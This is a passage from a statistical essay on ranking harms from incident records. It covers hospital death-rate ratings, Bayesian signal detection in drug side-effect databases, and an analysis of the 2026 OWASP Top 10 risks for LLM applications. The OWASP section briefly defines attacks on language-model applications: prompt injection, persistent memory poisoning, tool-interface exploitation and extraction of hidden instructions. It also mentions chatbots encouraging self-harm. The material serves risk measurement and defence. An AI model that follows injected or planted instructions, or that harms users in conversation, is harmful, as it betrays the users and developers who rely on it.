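The smallest hospitals had 90% more deaths than expected, but with a single target their median ratio was only 2% above average. With targets based on volume, each group's median ratio was close to its actual figure. Of the 93 smallest hospitals that had three stars under the single target, 43 dropped to two stars and 13 to one with the volume-based targets.

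Glance and colleagues conclude that Medicare's method doesn't distort the star ratings of hospitals with at least 25 cases, which was Medicare's minimum for publishing a hospital's results. Their figures only partly support this. Hospitals with 25 to 49 cases had 37% more deaths than expected, but the median estimate from Medicare's method was 2% below average. That error is large, even if it seldom changed a hospital's star rating.

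Some larger hospitals gained a star. Across all sizes, 131 of the 319 three-star hospitals rose to four stars. At most 37 of these were among the smallest hospitals, so at least 94 had 25 cases or more. The stars sort hospitals relative to one another, so a hospital can probably gain a star just because the estimates for small hospitals get worse.

The 25-case minimum prevents the publication of misleading estimates for the smallest hospitals, but it would have left out about a quarter of the hospitals in this study, including those with the highest death rates. Glance and colleagues think Medicare should report on these hospitals when the risks are especially high. They accept that this would wrongly label some good hospitals as poor.

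### What Medicare does now

According to Glance and colleagues, by 2020 developers had still not submitted any quality measures with such targets to the National Quality Forum, which reviewed measures for Medicare. In 2021 a Forum committee recommended continuing to endorse the heart-attack measure (National Quality Forum, 2021), and the Forum upheld the recommendation.

Medicare still uses hierarchical models and sends hospitals reports on their death rates. CMS (2026) reissued some of these reports in August 2026 to correct errors in the details. The errors had not affected the published results. A measure of severe complications in childbirth also uses a hierarchical logistic regression with an effect for each hospital (Quality Reporting Center, 2026). Its 34 risk variables all describe the patient's condition on arrival.

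Estimated death rates also affect how much Medicare pays hospitals, and the Quality Reporting Center's *Reviewing Your Fiscal Year 2026 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program Mortality and Complication* (2025) explains how. Deaths within 30 days make up 22% of a hospital's overall star rating, according to the Mayo Clinic's *30-Day Mortality Rates in Hospital Scoring*. The rating counts these deaths for only six conditions and procedures, which account for fewer than one in five Medicare hospital stays.

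## Side-effect reports for medicines: finding signals when exposure is unknown

Medicare knows how many heart-attack patients each hospital treated, but drug regulators who collect side-effect reports have no comparable count of the people who took each medicine. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report people who became ill after taking a medicine, but hardly anyone reports those who took it and stayed well. As *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer* explains, a database of such reports therefore can't give the risk of a side effect.

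AI incident databases have the same problem, and they resemble side-effect databases in other ways too. Reporting of side effects is very uneven. Few of the rashes that follow a measles vaccination reach the American vaccine database, but most cases of paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine do. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes three other distortions. People report a side effect more often after it becomes known, reports about similar drugs then increase too, and reports about any drug tend to peak soon after its launch.

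The main difference is the number of reports. The US Food and Drug Administration receives about two million reports a year of side effects, user errors and faulty products, according to its white paper on data mining. Even so, most pairs of a drug and a side effect have one report or none. Regulators search these pairs for signals, which are signs of a possible side effect that deserve investigation.

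### An expected count from the table's totals

The self-harm study estimated exposure from proxies such as web traffic. William DuMouchel's *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) describes a method that doesn't need exposure. It starts with a table with a row for each drug and a column for each medical event, such as liver failure. Each cell holds the number of reports that mention both. DuMouchel's example covered 1,398 drugs in the FDA's database.

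If drugs and events were unrelated, each drug would have the same mix of events as the whole database. The expected count for a cell is then

E = (reports for the drug × reports for the event) / all reports

Suppose a database has a million reports, of which 200 mention a certain drug and 50 mention liver failure. The expected number that mention both is 200 × 50 / 1,000,000, or 0.01. If one report mentions both, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 100.

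The calculation corrects for some uneven reporting. If doctors report everything about a new drug twice as often as for an old one, the drug's total doubles along with its count for each event, and the ratios hardly change. The same is true of an event that doctors report unusually often whatever the drug. But the calculation can't correct for publicity about one combination of drug and event, such as a news story linking the drug to liver failure.

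Differences between patients can also make the ratio misleading. Suppose older people account for half of the million reports, but for all the reports of this drug and all the reports of liver failure. Among older people alone, the expected count is 200 × 50 / 500,000, or 0.02, so the ratio falls from 100 to 50. Analysts can adjust for this by calculating expected counts within groups, such as age bands, and adding them up. *openEBGM* (Canida and Ihrie, 2017) is free software for DuMouchel's method that includes this adjustment.

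A simpler measure, the proportional reporting ratio, divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other reports. In the example, these shares are 1 in 200 and 49 in 999,800, so the ratio is 102. The FDA notes that this ratio does not adjust for small counts, and it uses DuMouchel's approach for that reason.

The allowance matters because the table has many cells. If a million cells each have an expected count of 0.01, about 10,000 of them will have at least one report by chance, and each of those will have a ratio of 100 or more.

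### One report where 0.01 were expected

DuMouchel's model treats each count as a Poisson count with mean λE, where λ is the true ratio for that drug and event. The prior for λ is a mixture of two gamma distributions:

λ ~ P · Gamma(a₁, b₁) + (1 − P) · Gamma(a₂, b₂)

A single gamma distribution worked for the Scottish districts, but it would fit poorly here because most drugs have nothing to do with most events, while a few drug-event pairs have ratios in the tens or hundreds. The mixture allows one group of pairs with ordinary ratios and another whose ratios vary widely. Analysts estimate the five values (P and the two pairs of a and b) by empirical Bayes, and a table this large provides plenty of data for doing so.

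The values in this example are assumptions chosen for convenience. A third of the pairs belong to the widely varying group, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. Its average ratio is 2, but most of its ratios are far lower and about 5% are above 10. The rest belong to the ordinary group, with a = 2 and b = 4, an average of 0.5 and few ratios above 1.5. For the cell with one report and 0.01 expected, the calculation goes as follows:

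1. The chance of exactly one report is 1.8% if the pair is in the widely varying group and 0.5% if it is in the ordinary group.
2. The report therefore raises the chance that the pair is in the widely varying group from 33% to 64%.
3. Within each group, the gamma-Poisson formula gives the estimated ratio. It is (1 + 0.2)/(0.01 + 0.1) = 10.9 in the widely varying group and (1 + 2)/(0.01 + 4) = 0.75 in the ordinary group.
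4. The average of the two, weighted by the chances in step 2, is 7.3.

Analysts usually quote a geometric mean instead, which averages the logarithm of λ and converts the result back. A small chance of a very high ratio affects this mean less. Shrinkage has reduced this cell's ratio from 100 to a geometric mean of 2.9.

To decide whether to raise a signal, analysts look at the lower end of the plausible range, which is the value that the true ratio has a 95% chance of exceeding. A common rule requires this value to be at least 2. The table shows results for this cell and three others under the same assumptions.

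| Reports | Expected reports | Raw ratio | Shrunk ratio | Lower end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 100 | 13 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 100 | 21 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The first three pairs have the same raw ratio, but only the one with three reports raises a signal. The pair with 20 reports has a much lower ratio than the pair with one report, but the lower end of its range is higher because the evidence that its true ratio is above 1 is stronger.

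The estimate from a single report depends heavily on the assumed prior. If only 10% of pairs belonged to the widely varying group, the shrunk ratio for the cell with one report would drop from 2.9 to 1.2, while the ratio for the cell with three reports would barely change, from 21 to 20.

An interval without shrinkage is less cautious. The exact Poisson interval for one report starts at a mean of 0.0253, which is 2.5 times the expected 0.01, so it would exclude a ratio of 1. Analysts can prevent most of these chance signals with a much cruder rule, which is to ignore every pair with fewer than three reports. If a database has a million pairs with 0.01 expected reports each, this rule cuts the chance signals from about 10,000 per database to about one in every six databases.

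### Fewer false alarms, later true ones

Shrinkage reduces the number of signals. *Safety Surveillance of Pneumococcal Vaccine Using Three Algorithms* found that the shrunk measure produced the fewest signals, but there was no reliable list of the vaccine's true side effects to show how many of the additional signals from the other measures were false.

Simulated data avoid that difficulty, because the researchers decide which side effects are real. One set of simulations had on average 11,407 drug-event pairs, of which 1,192 were true side effects. The proportional reporting ratio found 49% of these, and DuMouchel's method found 26%. But the simpler ratio also wrongly flagged 5% of the other pairs. It therefore produced about 510 false signals and 580 true ones, so nearly half of the investigations into them would have been wasted.

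Tests on real side effects show more clearly that a more cautious measure misses more of them. Over seven months, the US government announced label changes for 39 drugs because of 136 drug-event pairs. The proportional reporting ratio had flagged 77 of the pairs, including all 40 that the shrunk measure had flagged. It usually flagged those 40 earlier, in some cases by many years. Neither measure flagged the other 59 pairs.

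In a test on ten confirmed side effects of drugs that manufacturers had withdrawn, the shrunk measure detected seven, the proportional reporting ratio nine, and a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, all ten. Signals from the shrunk measure came an average of 14 months before withdrawal, while those from the odds ratio came 30 months before. Another 16 months of use could mean many more injuries from a drug dangerous enough to withdraw.

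These two tests included only true side effects, so false alarms did not count against the simpler measures. A rule that flagged every pair immediately would have got a perfect score. The tests also compared the measures at their usual thresholds, which were not equally strict.

A much larger test applied 15 rules, based on five measures, to 220 products in seven databases. The choice of threshold strongly affected performance, but with suitable thresholds all five measures could perform about equally well. Another test kept the shrinkage but replaced the usual threshold with a limit on the expected share of false signals. The new rule detected 87% of the known signals that had more than three reports, on average 15.8 months before the safety committee began to investigate.

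So most of the delay probably came from demanding too much evidence, not from shrinkage itself. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) draws a similar conclusion. It recommends using the lower end of the interval, but warns that a threshold above 1 may miss side effects whose risk the medicine raises only modestly. To limit false alarms, it prefers raising the minimum number of reports instead.

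Under each of these rules, a drug can have many reports of a side effect without producing a signal. *Application of an empiric Bayesian data mining algorithm to reports of pancreatitis* (2004) found no signal for three antipsychotic drugs, although one of them had 88 reports of pancreatitis. Widely used drugs have many reports of all kinds of side effects, so the expected count may have been nearly as high.

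### How one drug's reports hide another's

The expected count comes from reports on other drugs, so it is a fair baseline only if most of those drugs don't cause the event. If one drug causes the event very often, or attracts a very large number of reports of it, the expected count rises for the other drugs and can hide their real signals. Drug-safety researchers call this masking.

Suppose a million reports include 10,000 about drug A and 2,000 about drug B. A rare bone disease appears in 1,000 of the million, including 900 of drug A's reports and three of drug B's. Drug B's expected count is 2,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 2, so its ratio of observed to expected reports is an unremarkable 1.5. If the analyst removes all of drug A's reports, 100 reports of the disease remain among 990,000. Drug B's expected count falls to about 0.2, and its ratio rises to about 15.

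A real bone disease shows almost this pattern. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, published in October 2026, examined reports of bone death outside the jaw. A few groups of drugs dominated the reports, including an HIV drug that was the subject of lawsuits. The study's 34 negative-control drugs should have had ratios around 1, but their median ratio was 0.16. Removing the reports for osteoporosis drugs and the HIV drug, which accounted for 58% of all cases, raised the median to 0.38. Removing the reports for steroids as well raised it to 0.44.

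The COVID-19 vaccines provided a larger test, because they quickly added a huge number of reports to the European database. Micallef, Dogné and colleagues (2023), in *An exploratory study of the impact of COVID-19 vaccine spontaneous reporting*, recalculated 52 known signals without the vaccine reports and found that those reports had masked five of them. One was heavy menstrual bleeding with caplacizumab, a drug for a rare clotting disorder. The lower end of the confidence interval for its reporting odds ratio was 0.98 with the vaccine reports, just short of a signal, and 3.47 without them.

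Extra reports can also strengthen signals. If the vaccine reports rarely mention an event, they make it look rarer in the database as a whole, which raises every other drug's ratio for it. The vaccine reports strengthened 35 of the 52 signals and weakened 15, and one signal existed only because of them.

Mild masking is common. Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, studied almost 50,000 drug-event pairs and found some masking in about 60% of them in the European database. They classified it as important in only 0.003%, mostly for rarely reported events. Removing each event's strongest masking drug revealed 974 new signals, some of them true side effects. That is roughly 2% of the pairs, so even masking not classified as important can push a pair below the signal threshold.

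Shrinkage can't correct masking, because the error is in the expected count. Analysts can remove the dominant drug, as in these studies, or change the comparison group. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* compared drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with one another, but methylphenidate accounted for 51.3% of the reports in that group. The study therefore repeated the analysis with all reports about children as the comparison group.

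### Sixty-two events that always get a review

The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of the most serious events, called designated medical events. The agency and national regulators give special attention to reports that mention any of them, "irrespective of statistical criteria", according to the agency's *Signal management* page.

When the agency published the list in August 2016, it had 62 items, including anaphylactic shock, blindness and liver failure, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The agency's broader list of important medical events had 7,525 terms in January 2023, far too many to treat this way.

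The 2017 guideline explains how the agency chooses the terms. The core of the list is events that are usually caused by medicines, so even one report makes a drug a plausible cause. The agency then adds serious events that reviewers should not miss. It leaves out problems specific to one product and conditions common in the general population, since many patients would have had those conditions anyway. It plans to revise the list as it gains experience.

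These events have a high prior probability of being linked to the drug. A statistical model could include that prior, but one report still wouldn't be enough to raise a signal. Suppose that, in the earlier example, 90% of pairs with a certain event belong to the widely varying group, instead of a third. One report where 0.01 were expected would then give a shrunk ratio of about 6, but the lower end of its interval would still be only about 0.65. To act on a single report, regulators need a rule that doesn't depend on the lower end of an interval.

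There is good evidence that ratios alone aren't enough for finding drug safety signals. Between 1986 and 2020, regulators, companies and researchers announced 4,520 signals, not counting those from studies of new statistical methods. Only 54% stood out statistically in the World Health Organization's global database by the year they were announced. About half rested on experts' assessments of individual reports.

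It is less clear whether the list itself has helped. Events now on it accounted for 919 of the 4,520 signals. These signals had a median of 15 reports, compared with 20 for the others, and the median time from first report to announcement was about ten years in both groups. Both medians for the listed events should have been much lower if the list were making regulators act on the first few reports, but the agency only published it in 2016, near the end of the period, so most of these signals can't show whether it works.

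The quality of the reports made a bigger difference. When reports were well documented, with details such as the dose, timing and outcome, the median time to an announcement was only two years for events on the list and three years for the others.

### What would carry over to AI incidents

To use DuMouchel's expected counts, analysts of AI incidents would need a table with two dimensions, such as products and harm categories. Many incidents are hard to assign to a product. A mother who gets a call in her daughter's cloned voice seldom learns which program made it, and the police may never find out. If analysts have only one count for each harm category, they have no row and column totals from which to calculate expected counts.

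The method could work for incidents that name a product. The MIT tracker's June 2026 export had 1,498 incidents, 42 of them in human-computer interaction. If a product had 20 incidents in all, we would expect 20 × 42 / 1,498, or 0.56, of them to be in that domain. Three would be about 5 times the expected number, and the chance of three or more would be about 2%. That could justify reading the three cases closely, but with hundreds of products and harms to check, some results like this would occur by chance.

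However, the ratio would compare a product's mix of incidents with the mix in the whole database, so it would not measure a rate. AI products also differ in purpose even more than medicines do. A companion app is very unlikely to fabricate a citation in a court filing, so most of its incidents will involve conversations with users. Its ratio for harms from conversations will therefore be high even if those harms are rare per conversation. Comparing it only with other companion apps would be fairer, but would leave very few incidents.

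Masking would probably be worse for AI than for medicines, because a few companies dominate the market. If most recorded cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm involve ChatGPT, they will raise the expected count for every other chatbot. And if all chatbots encouraged self-harm equally often relative to their other harms, none would stand out, however high the rate. DuMouchel's method also can't show whether self-harm is a more frequent AI harm than fraud, because it removes the differences between categories that a ranking would measure.

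A list of designated events is easier to apply to AI incidents, since it needs neither exposure data nor a second dimension. Experts could review every case of certain severe harms in an incident database, even if there is only one.

The hard part is choosing events that point to AI as the cause. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so many people who die by suicide will have used one recently, and most of those deaths may have nothing to do with it. "Suicide of a chatbot user" would be a poor entry for the list, for the same reason that the European list omits common conditions. "Suicide after a chatbot discussed methods with the user" would be much better, but reviewers could recognise such a case only if they could read the conversation.

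## The 2026 OWASP analysis: ranking twenty AI security risks from incident records

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a widely used Top 10 of security risks in applications built on large language models. Security teams use it to decide which risks to defend against first. Earlier editions relied on expert judgement alone. The list's founder, Steve Wilson, told the security company ReversingLabs that the August 2026 edition was the first with enough incident data to influence the ranking.

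*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) ranks 20 risks from incident records and finds that the ranking agrees only weakly with an expert vote. Kyriakos Lambros co-leads the Top 10 project, but he and Wilson present the analysis as exploratory and unofficial. Chance is a smaller problem here than in most of the earlier cases, because the average category has about 200 records. The bigger problem is that the language models used to sort the records often put them in the wrong category.

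### Mostly software flaws

Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records and labelled 6,639 of them. Of the labelled records, 6,297 come from three public databases of software vulnerabilities: CVE, the GitHub Advisory Database and OSV. The other 342 are records of AI harms from the AIAAIC Repository, mostly summaries of news stories.

About 95% of these "incidents" are vulnerability records, which describe flaws in products whether or not anyone has exploited them, so they may not have harmed anyone. Each record counts once, whether the flaw is in software with a million users or in a hobby project. The same flaw can also appear in more than one of the databases. Outsiders can't easily check for duplicates because Lambros and Wilson publish their labels and most of the texts, but not the original record numbers.

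The vulnerability records came from a search for AI-related keywords, which also returned many that have nothing to do with language models. The labelling models placed 2,394 records, more than a third, outside all 20 categories. Ten of the categories come from the 2025 list and six are new candidates. The last four are narrower risks that the project merges into one of the first ten.

### Three models and one reviewer

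Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) separately assigned each record to one of the 20 categories or labeled it "out of scope". To measure how often the labels were right, Lambros and Wilson checked 323 of them by hand, and a single reviewer judged 1,200 records.

Precision, the share of a category's labels that are correct, was 93% for both prompt injection and supply chain risks. In prompt injection, text fed to a model makes it behave in ways the developer did not intend. Supply chain risks come from outside components such as ready-made models. Precision was only 13% for attacks on the vector databases that many applications use to look up relevant text. The models often confused these attacks with data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

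Some of the precision estimates are based on almost no data. The estimate for one category, a way of undoing a model's safety training, is 33%, based on a single checked label, which was wrong. The analysis starts from a flat prior, which treats every precision from 0 to 100% as equally likely and is equivalent to having already seen one correct and one wrong label. Adding the checked label gives one correct out of three. The 90% interval runs from 3% to 78%.

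The reviewer first judged each of the 1,200 records from its text alone, then saw the models' votes and made a final decision. The first judgement differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases, but the final one in only 553, or 46%. If both figures cover all 1,200 records, the reviewer switched to the models' answer in at least about 340. Some of those changes probably corrected the reviewer's own mistakes, but the models still influenced the answer key that Lambros and Wilson used to test them.

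The reviewer also wrote the ranking. Lambros and Wilson call the single reviewer their central limitation and want a second person to judge the same records independently.

### Correcting a count for labelling errors

Labelling errors change a category's count in two ways. Some records in the category don't belong there, and others that do belong are somewhere else. Precision measures the first problem and recall, the share of true cases that the classifier finds, measures the second. The correction is

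true count = labelled count × precision / recall

If a category has 100 labels and a precision of 13%, 13 of the labels are correct. If recall is 50%, those 13 are half of the true cases, so the true count is 26. The table shows how much this estimate depends on recall.

| Labelled count | Precision | Recall | Corrected count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 13% | 100% | 13 |
| 100 | 13% | 50% | 26 |
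| 100 | 13% | 13% | 100 |
| 100 | 13% | 1% | 1,300 |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 186 |

Low precision makes the corrected count smaller, because wrongly labelled records have to be removed. But Lambros and Wilson write that low-precision categories get "large upward corrections" because so many of their labels are wrong. The corrected count is higher than the labelled count only when recall is lower than precision, so a category with 13% precision would need a recall below 13%. The mistake may be only in the explanation, not the calculation, but it could lead readers to think that a category full of misfiled records is bigger than it looks.

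Low precision does make a count less certain. If precision is between 8% and 18%, 100 labels include 8 to 18 correct ones, so the highest possible count is more than twice the lowest. If precision is between 88% and 98%, the highest is only about 11% above the lowest.

To include this uncertainty, Lambros and Wilson used a Bayesian model with a negative binomial distribution instead of a Poisson. They drew 16,000 sets of plausible values for the precision, recall and true rate of each category. They ranked the categories in each draw, much as Marshall and Spiegelhalter did with the fertility clinics, and reported each category's median rank with a 90% interval.

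### When nobody has measured recall

For 16 of the 20 categories, Lambros and Wilson had no direct measurement of recall among the AI-harm records. They assumed it was about 1%, an assumption they call conservative.

The prior on recall is a strong assumption. It is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 101, which gives a 95% chance that recall is below 3%. The correction divides the number of correct labels by recall, so at the prior's median it multiplies that number by about 146. The multiplier could plausibly be anything from 34 to 2,000.

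The collection is too small for a recall of 1% to be plausible in any category with more than a few labels. Suppose the models put ten AI-harm records in a category. Precision was also unmeasured for these records, and the flat prior averages 50%, so about five of the labels would be correct. If those five were 1% of the true cases, there would be 500 true cases, but the whole collection has only 342 AI-harm records.

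Lambros and Wilson use recall to describe the classifier, so it covers only the records the classifier was given. A low recall would make more sense if it also included harms that never reached a database.

The assumption could also distort the ranking, because it applies to only one of the two sources. Under the simple formula, 20 AI-harm labels with 50% precision and 1% recall would give an estimate of 1,000 incidents, the same as 1,000 security labels with 90% precision and 90% recall. The effect on the published ranks depends on how the full model combines the two sources. Rerunning it with several priors for recall would show how large the effect is.

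Lambros and Wilson describe correcting each category separately and mention no pooling across them. Pooling might have been more useful for the error rates than for the incident rates, since the same models sorted every category. For the category with a single checked label, an analyst could replace the flat prior with one based on the other categories. If precision in those categories were typically 70%, and the analyst gave that figure as much weight as four checked labels, the estimated precision would be 56% instead of 33%.

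This would work less well for categories with unclear boundaries, where errors are more common. A prior for recall would also have to come from the four categories in which Lambros and Wilson measured it, which is very little data but better than assuming 1%.

### Where the experts and the records disagree

The expert ranking comes from a survey in which about 29 practitioners scored the importance of each risk. OWASP (2026) credits the list to "hundreds of AI security experts". That many people may well have contributed to the document, but far fewer took part in the survey.

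Lambros and Wilson compared the two rankings using weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large differences more than small ones. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Lambros points out in *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (RockCyber, 2026) that this range includes both chance-level and moderate agreement.

The table shows the five risks with the largest disagreements, with 90% intervals in brackets.

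| Risk | Rank by expert vote | Rank by incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 1 (1 to 2) | 12 (4 to 18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2 to 7) | 16 (6 to 20) |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 (5 to 9) | 16 (6 to 20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9 to 16) | 2 (1 to 5) |
| Weaponized LLM abuse | 17 (13 to 20) | 8 (3 to 15) |

In persistent memory poisoning, an attacker plants instructions or false information in the memory that an AI system keeps between sessions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, and attackers can exploit it.

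Only prompt injection and misinformation have intervals that don't overlap. Both rankings place sensitive information disclosure, in which an application reveals private data, near the top. Its incident rank is also among the more certain, between about first and sixth.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that, according to OWASP's document, prompt injection would miss the top ten if risks were ranked by incidents alone. The corrected data don't establish this, because prompt injection could rank as high as fourth. The interval is probably wide because of recall and because other categories have similar rates. Poor precision can't explain it, since 93% of the labels for prompt injection were correct.

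The new risks have wide intervals because a count near zero is compatible with many true cases. Persistent memory poisoning has almost no recorded incidents, but it could still rank sixth. By the rule of three, finding no cases is compatible with an average of up to three findable ones. If the classifier finds only 1% of true cases, three findable cases could mean 300 true ones, so even a category with no recorded incidents could rank fairly high.

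### Why prompt injection has few records

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to good defences, writing that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". In the RockCyber commentary, Lambros gives a different reason, which is that a CVE record describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product, while prompt injection often has no faulty version and no patch. The model is following instructions in untrusted text, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken.

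If defences stop most attacks, the rate of successful attacks really is low, at least while the defences keep working, but if the databases leave out successful attacks, the true rate could be high. To tell which explanation is right, analysts would need to know how many attacks were attempted and how many succeeded.

An attack may have few recorded incidents because it is rare, unreported or well defended against. Low counts therefore can't support the conclusion in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's commentary, that "low incident counts mean the defenses are working".

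The way the models label records may also lower the count. Each record gets one category, but prompt injection is a method and several other categories are results. If an attacker uses it to extract private data, the record could go under either prompt injection or information disclosure. Lambros and Wilson describe this problem for prompt injection and "hidden context exposure". Attackers often expose an application's hidden instructions to write a better injection, which makes these records hard for the models to classify.

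Lambros and Wilson say the public record hasn't caught up yet with the two new risks. This explanation is plausible and a good reason to listen to experts about new threats, but a threat that never becomes common would also have few incidents at first. A better test would be to record the experts' ranking now and compare it with the incidents of the next few years.

### One deepfake, three categories

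The disagreement between the expert ranking and the incident-based ranking is largest for misinformation. The analysis gives a 99% probability that the two rankings place it in different parts of the list. Lambros and Wilson point out that this is not the probability that experts underrate the risk.

Classification is difficult partly because the models have to assign a single category and three of the categories overlap. A deepfake video that spreads political lies is misinformation because its content is false. It is also weaponized abuse because someone made it to do harm, and it may be a "cross-modal safety bypass" because it uses video to get past a content filter.

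Suppose each of the three categories has 100 clear cases, and another 300 cases fit all three. If the models label all 300 as misinformation, that category will have 400 incidents and the other two will have 100 each. Different models could label them all as weaponized abuse, which would then have the 400 incidents instead. Correcting for precision doesn't solve this, because the reviewer who decides which labels are correct has to make the same arbitrary choice.

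An analyst could let each record belong to several categories, which would give all three a count of 400, or merge the three categories into one with a count of 600. Merging loses detail, but the merged count doesn't depend on which of three reasonable labels a model assigns.

Lambros and Wilson attribute the high incident rank of misinformation to the many deepfakes and disinformation campaigns in AIAAIC. They give a similar reason for the 863 incidents of weaponized abuse. But the labelled collection has only 342 records from AIAAIC, so at least 521 of the 863 must come from the vulnerability databases, which mostly describe software flaws. Either many of these records are in the wrong category, or the explanation is incomplete.

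The deepfakes also don't support the warning in OWASP's document. According to Invicti, the document says that a model's confident wrong answer can trigger a wrong action in another system, and that the record shows this happens "more often than the vote assumes". For example, a coding assistant might invent a security flaw and send an engineer to investigate it. That is a real risk, but a deepfake of a politician is a different kind of event, so analysts would have to count the wrong answers separately to support the warning.

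### Three-quarters vote, one-quarter incidents

The final ranking gives the expert vote a weight of 0.75 and the incident data a weight of 0.25. Lambros and Wilson combined them as follows:

1. Draw one plausible set of incident rates and one plausible expert ranking.
2. Add the incident rates of the four narrower risks to those of the broader risks they belong to. For the vote, the broader risk keeps the better of the two ranks.
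3. Convert both sets of results to a common scale, the number of standard deviations above or below the average.
4. Multiply each risk's vote score by 0.75 and its incident score by 0.25, and add them.
5. Sort the risks by total score, and repeat for all 16,000 draws.

With these weights, a risk that trails another by one standard deviation in the vote must lead by more than three in the incident data to overtake it. Lambros and Wilson set the weights by judgement, without estimating how reliable each source is. They favoured the vote because they see the list as a product of expert consensus and the data as a noisy check on it. That is reasonable given the labelling problems, but it means the final list can't independently support the vote.

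The vote alone determined the positions of three risks: data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption, in which attackers run up an application's computing costs. Nearly all their incidents come from one of the two sources, so Lambros and Wilson could not use the other as a check. The table shows the published list, which broadly follows the order of their analysis.

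| 2026 position | Risk | 2025 position | Evidence used in the analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Vote and incidents |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Vote and incidents |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Vote and incidents |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Vote and incidents |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Vote only |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Vote only |
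| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Vote and incidents |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Vote and incidents |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Vote only |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Vote and incidents |

Unbounded consumption's own incident data therefore contributed nothing to its four-place rise, the largest of any risk. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, rose three places. In a press release from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes it as the risk for which the experts' judgments and the incident data match most clearly.

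The working group also kept the six new candidates off the list, so it isn't the top ten of all 20. In a rough calculation from the ranks, persistent memory poisoning, which ranked 4th in the vote and 16th in incidents, has a weighted average of 7.0. MCP tool exploitation has 9.25 and misinformation 10.25, so both new risks would come ahead of misinformation, which is seventh on the published list. The list still covers some of the memory risk, because OWASP broadened its prompt injection entry to include attacks that persist in memory.

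Lambros and Wilson report tiers instead of exact positions. Prompt injection and information disclosure lead, with a 99% and a 95% chance, respectively, of being in the top three. A simpler version of the blend that uses only ranks reverses their order, so they don't rank either one first. Excessive agency, supply chain and data poisoning form the middle tier.

The other five risks are in the bottom tier. Unbounded consumption has about a one-in-three chance of reaching the top five, and each of the other four has less than a one-in-twenty chance. Lambros and Wilson don't rank those four because their simulated positions overlap so much. The published list still numbers them from seven to ten, so a reader could easily attach meaning to differences the analysis couldn't detect.

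### Would better classifiers change the order?

Lambros and Wilson tested whether four frontier language models would label the records better than the classifier behind the 2026 ranking. They fixed the rules in advance so that they could not choose a favourable test afterwards. On balanced accuracy, which weights rare and common classes equally, the existing classifier scored 0.863 and the language models scored between 0.691 and 0.744.

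They then ranked the categories using the existing classifier's labels and compared the order with one based on the reviewer's judgements. The correlation was 0.918, where 1 means an identical order. None of the other models produced a clearly better order.

It is unclear which classifier won. In one part of their analysis, Lambros and Wilson describe three models that labelled every record and could answer "out of scope". In another, the existing classifier never gives that answer, and the same three models are among its four challengers. About 38% of the reviewer's 1,200 cases are out of scope, so if the second account is right, the existing classifier mislabelled at least that share. The challenger that was best at identifying out-of-scope cases found about half of them.

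The test is also out of date. Three of the challengers, Llama 405B, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large, are from 2024, and Qwen3 is from 2025. Much stronger models were available by August 2026, so the result doesn't rule out that a current model would do better.

The expert ranking comes from a survey, so relabelling incidents could not change it, yet Lambros and Wilson conclude that it is robust because no classifier changed it. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, that the order of the incident ranking doesn't depend much on which of these models labels the records. Because the records all came from the same collection, the test can't show whether that collection represents real attacks.

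In a smaller test on different records, the models labelled 46 incidents involving AI agents that another OWASP group had collected, and matched that group's labels for 26% of them, or about 12. Since about three-quarters of the labels differed, the result is better evidence that the categories are hard to apply consistently, although Lambros and Wilson describe it as modest corroboration.

### Counts without exposure or severity

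Even with a perfect classifier, the incident ranking would have no denominator. The model's "rates" measure how often each category appears in the databases, not how often a system with that weakness comes to harm.

This matters most for new technology. Suppose attackers poison the memory of 10 of the 2,000 products that have memory, while 500 out of a million products leak private data. The record would show 50 times as many leaks, but memory poisoning would affect 5 products per thousand and leaks only 0.5, so a ranking by rate instead of count would put memory poisoning first. The experts may have reasoned similarly when they ranked memory poisoning fourth.

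Each record also counts equally in the incident data, whether an attacker learned one customer's name or took over a company's systems. The experts scored importance, which probably includes severity as well as frequency, so the two rankings can disagree somewhat without either being wrong. Vulnerability databases often include severity scores, which a later analysis could use for most of the records, but the AI-harm records would need a comparable scale.

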